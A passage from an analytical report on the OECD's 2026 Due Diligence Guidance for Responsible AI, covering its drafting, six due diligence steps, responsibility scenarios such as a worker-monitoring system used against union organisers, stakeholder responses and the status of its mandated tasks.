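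The merger also did not move the group's largest project, the due diligence guidance, into GPAI's approval process. The OECD's own committees approved the guidance eighteen months later, and its foreword does not mention the GPAI Plenary. The group still had its own web page in November 2026, but this is weak evidence that it was still meeting, because the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page described the guidance as still in development nine months after it was published.

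## From comparing frameworks to guidance for companies, 2023 to 2026

By November 2023 the OECD had found that the leading risk frameworks follow much the same steps. This finding gave companies no guidance on practical cases, such as when a customer uses a company's AI system to harm someone. The OECD's guidelines on responsible business conduct already covered harm through business partners, and two decisions by governments encouraged the OECD to apply those guidelines to AI.

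The first was the 2023 update of the guidelines, which now call on companies to carry out due diligence on harm related to science, technology and innovation, according to the foreword to the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. OECD Watch reports that its members fought hard for the guidelines to cover harm from technology. Then, in May 2024, ministers adopted the revised OECD AI Principles and instructed the Digital Policy Committee, through AIGO, to develop "further practical guidance" on them. Due diligence had been one of the expert group's tasks since 2023, so the instruction gave political support to a project already under way.

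### From draft to publication

The Digital Policy Committee oversaw the project through AIGO, and the Investment Committee through its Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct. The text therefore had to satisfy both officials working on AI policy and officials working on the conduct of multinational companies.

Little of the drafting took place in public, but an endnote in the guidance describes an early stage. *Advancing accountability in AI* introduced the idea of grouping companies by their activities, and a draft paper on actors, issues and terminology developed it further. The OECD says the working parties discussed this draft in November 2022, but the draft has a 2023 reference number and followed a February 2023 report, so they probably discussed it in November 2023.

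The two committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026. The OECD published it on 19 February, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, and presented it at the AI Impact Summit in India. The foreword credits the expert group's work, but the OECD does not attribute any passage to the group. The practical examples also draw on existing frameworks, desk research and consultations with experts, so the group's own contribution is hard to identify.

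### Three groups of companies and six steps

The guidance covers the whole chain of businesses behind an AI system, divided into three groups. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, code, computing power, chips and investment. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates the system. Group 3 uses AI in its own business, in any industry. A bank that buys a loan-scoring model belongs to Group 3, and could also belong to Group 2 if it modifies the model.

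Most of the practical examples are for Group 2. The guidance does not cover mining raw materials or manufacturing hardware components, because the OECD has separate guidance on those supply chains.

The six steps come from the OECD's general due diligence guidance of 2018. The bank might apply them as follows:

1. **Embed responsible conduct in policies and management.** The bank makes a senior manager responsible, sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and tells suppliers what it expects of them.
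2. **Identify and assess harm.** It lists its AI systems, checks all of them briefly and studies the riskiest in depth. It also works out its own part in each harm and decides which to deal with first.
3. **Stop, prevent or reduce harm.** It corrects or suspends the scoring system and presses the supplier to fix faults in the model.
4. **Track the results.** It monitors the system's decisions and checks whether the corrections worked.
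5. **Communicate.** It publishes the main risks, how it ranked them and what it did about them, while protecting commercial secrets.
6. **Provide remedy.** It puts right the harm to applicants whom it wrongly refused, or helps to do so.

The OECD expects companies to work on these steps at the same time and to repeat them. A company that cannot deal with every risk at once should start with the most significant, judged by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how reversible it is. The OECD gives the example of a biased system that leads a government to cancel financial aid for thousands of families, a harm that is severe because it affects so many people.

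The guidance has no formula for weighing a rare but grave harm against a common but mild one. A company should monitor both, be ready to respond to the one it considers more significant, and show that its ranking is credible. This is flexible, but two companies could rank the same risks differently and both follow the guidance.

The developer of a general-purpose model faces a further difficulty because thousands of businesses may use its product. The OECD suggests concentrating on the areas of greatest risk. It also suggests that companies focus their checks on "control points", the few firms that deal with many others, such as chip makers, developers of foundation models and very large online platforms. If those firms carry out due diligence, their customers have less to check. But customers have the least influence over such firms, and the OECD acknowledges that it may be difficult or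 impossible to stop doing business with some of them.

### The tables of related provisions

Each step begins with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The table for the second step includes Article 9(2) of the EU AI Act, the "map" function of NIST's framework and the planning section of ISO/IEC 42001, among others. The OECD warns that the tables are "not an equivalency framework", since the provisions can differ in scope and nature. So the bank cannot assume that complying with Article 9(2) completes the second step.

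The references also vary in precision. They usually point to one or two articles of the EU's directive on corporate due diligence, but the first table cites everything from item 1.1.1 to item 9.6.3 of Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, which gives the reader almost no help in finding the relevant items.

The tables list related provisions in 18 frameworks for the first step but in only seven for the sixth, on remedy. The EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the ISO standards are missing from the table on remedy. The actual gap is slightly smaller, because the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems includes access to remedies, which the OECD lists under the third step.

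### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. A company that **causes** harm should stop it and provide remedy. A company **contributes** if its actions combine with those of others to cause harm, or if it substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause harm. The company should then end its contribution, remedy its share and use its influence over the others involved. A company is **directly linked** if its products, services or operations are connected to the harm only through a business partner. The company should press the partner to act but does not have to provide remedy itself.

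In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, Company X sells a system for monitoring workers. The system analyses camera footage, emails and internal messages, and can flag employees who often speak negatively about their employer. Company A buys it for a warehouse. Company A has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It uses the system's output to help decide whom to dismiss, and dismisses people it believes are organising a union.

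Company A causes the harm because it makes the dismissals. Company X contributes to it because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely. Company X should therefore end its contribution and help remedy the harm. It could also pressure Company A, for example by withholding updates or customer support.

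In a variation, a university gets access to the same system to study productivity but also uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The OECD concludes that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use was unlikely to cause harm and the customer was not an obvious risk. Company X would presumably still be directly linked to the harm through its product, although the OECD does not say so in the scenario.

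The comparison gives sellers a good reason to check their customers, but its implications for design are less clear. The system has the same weak safeguards in both cases, and they are partly why the university's staff suffer. If weak safeguards count against Company X when the buyer has a bad record, they should arguably also count somewhat against it when the buyer seems respectable.

A company's involvement in a harm can also change over time. In another scenario, a developer buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling graphic pictures. At first the developer is only directly linked to this harm, but it may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing to address the harm.

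### What the guidance adds on engagement and remedy

The OECD claims its approach fills gaps in other frameworks, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remedy. Stakeholders are people whose rights or interests an AI system could affect, and their representatives. They include workers who label data and people the system makes decisions about.

Engagement should be part of all six steps. A company should give these people truthful and complete information, and a chance to comment before it makes major decisions that may affect them. It should respond to their views and make a special effort to reach those most at risk. Before the bank decides what the system will explain, it might ask consumer groups which reasons for refusal applicants find hardest to challenge.

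The OECD also recognizes that a large company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to consult people at several stages of each one. The company can instead hold broader discussions and apply the lessons to individual products. Consultation on a particular product may be practical only where the risk is high. This is realistic, but it leaves the company to decide which products need consultation, sometimes before it has heard from the people who would know.

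Remedy should return people, as far as possible, to the position they would have been in without the harm. For someone wrongly refused a loan, that could mean a new decision, compensation, an apology and changes to the system. People can seek remedy from the company, through a court or through a complaints procedure. However, the guidance gives only two practical examples for this sixth step, compared with 28 for the first, which covers a company's internal management.

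The OECD's guidelines also provide a way to pursue complaints about companies outside the courts. Each participating government has a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles these complaints. Anyone can bring a case, and the office can arrange mediation, make recommendations and issue a final statement. The guidance may help these offices interpret the guidelines in cases about AI. The guidance remains voluntary for companies, although governments have committed to promoting the guidelines.

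### How unions, campaigners and business responded

TUAC and OECD Watch objected to the guidance's "risk-agnostic" approach, meaning that it does not list AI risks with a recommended response to each. The OECD argues that understanding of these risks keeps changing, so a text without a fixed list will stay useful for longer. It adds that existing frameworks cover different risks and that each company should identify its own priorities.

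OECD Watch considers it a serious gap that the final text does not identify many human and environmental risks. It wanted detailed examples of harm to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also criticises the guidance for not addressing governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI, and for not describing the weaknesses of other standards. Still, it values that the guidance applies the six steps to AI, covers suppliers and users as well as developers, and emphasises engaging with affected people. It recommends that civil society groups use the guidance in complaints and policy work.

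TUAC is more critical of the guidance, which its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, calls "little more than a collection of broadly available information". Unions had wanted specific recommendations that they could compare with a company's practices and use to press for changes. TUAC also objects that the guidance omits the role of collective bargaining in regulating AI.

Some of this criticism goes too far. The guidance mentions harmful practices in data labelling, and the scenario about Company X is about the dismissal of union organisers, but TUAC complains that the OECD fails to acknowledge violations of labour rights in the AI industry or the use of AI against unions. The guidance also lists eight kinds of high-risk use, including recruitment, policing and border control, and advises companies not to help governments repress peaceful protest.

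The main objection is still persuasive. A company can learn from the scenario who is responsible when an employer uses monitoring against a union, but not what limits on monitoring would be acceptable. The wish to keep the text up to date does not fully explain the omission, because the OECD could have put a list of risks in an annex and revised it. The OECD itself described several such risks in its blog post announcing the guidance, including low pay and psychological distress among data workers, the energy and water use of data centres, leaks of personal data, and deepfakes.

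The position of business is harder to establish, because Business at OECD reviewed the text but the foreword does not record what it asked for. Several passages address common concerns of companies. For example, smaller firms can do less, and due diligence requires improvement rather than perfection. These passages do not prove that business groups shaped the text, because the OECD's general guidelines already allow for a company's size and resources.

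### Signs of use

Most evidence of uptake is promotion and advice. The Australian National Contact Point for the OECD guidelines publicised the guidance on its website. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised that the guidance could inform companies' human rights and supply chain policies, and may help them comply with due diligence laws. The OECD, however, warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for compliance. Petterson argues that any enterprise can and should apply the guidance.

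None of these sources reports that a company changed its practice, a government wrote the guidance into law or a contact point relied on it in a case. By early December 2026 the guidance had been available for less than ten months, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that it has had little effect.

### The five tasks and their results

The OECD has largely completed the first task, mapping the frameworks. It began with the 2023 comparison and extended it in the 2026 tables, which include newer texts such as South Korea's AI Basic Act. The tables follow the six due diligence steps instead of the four steps named in the mandate. They omit UNESCO and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, all of which the mandate lists.

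The guidance does much of the second task, **comparing terms and finding gaps**, in its glossary. According to an endnote, for example, deploying a system under the OECD AI Principles means making it available for use, whereas a "deployer" under the EU AI Act is an organisation that uses one. The bank that bought the scoring model is therefore a deployer under EU law but a Group 3 user in the OECD's terms. The analysis of gaps is less complete, because the OECD identifies engagement and remedy as general weaknesses of other frameworks but does not explain what each framework lacks.

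The guidance fulfils the third task, turning the comparison into due diligence practice. It also advises companies to try to ensure that any tool they use to measure or reduce risk has been tested and has "proven, quantifiable utility". The OECD does not apply this test to the tools in its own earlier catalogue, although the guidance refers readers to that catalogue for more specific resources.

The fourth task, **the study of certification schemes**, appears to have no published result. Neither the foreword to the guidance nor the group's web page mentions one. In separate work, an outside body, the Forum on Information and Democracy (2024), proposed a label for AI systems that would involve a self-assessment followed by certification from an accredited independent body. It also explored how the label could fit the OECD's forthcoming guidance.

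The OECD has announced the fifth result, **the interactive online tool**, but its launch is unconfirmed. In February 2026 it promised a navigation tool "later this year", with updates on new frameworks and examples of use. The Australian contact point said the tool would come in the week of 29 June to 3 July, which marked the 50th anniversary of the business guidelines.

In September, however, the OECD's page on technology and business conduct presented the guidance without mentioning a tool. On 4 December, the OECD.AI menu shown with the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* listed the catalogue, an incident monitor and several other tools, but none for due diligence.

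The tool may be elsewhere on the OECD's websites, which are not always up to date, as its November 2026 page on the group showed. If the launch has been delayed, that also affects the dispute over specific risks, because OECD Watch expects the online examples to apply the guidance to particular risks and types of company.
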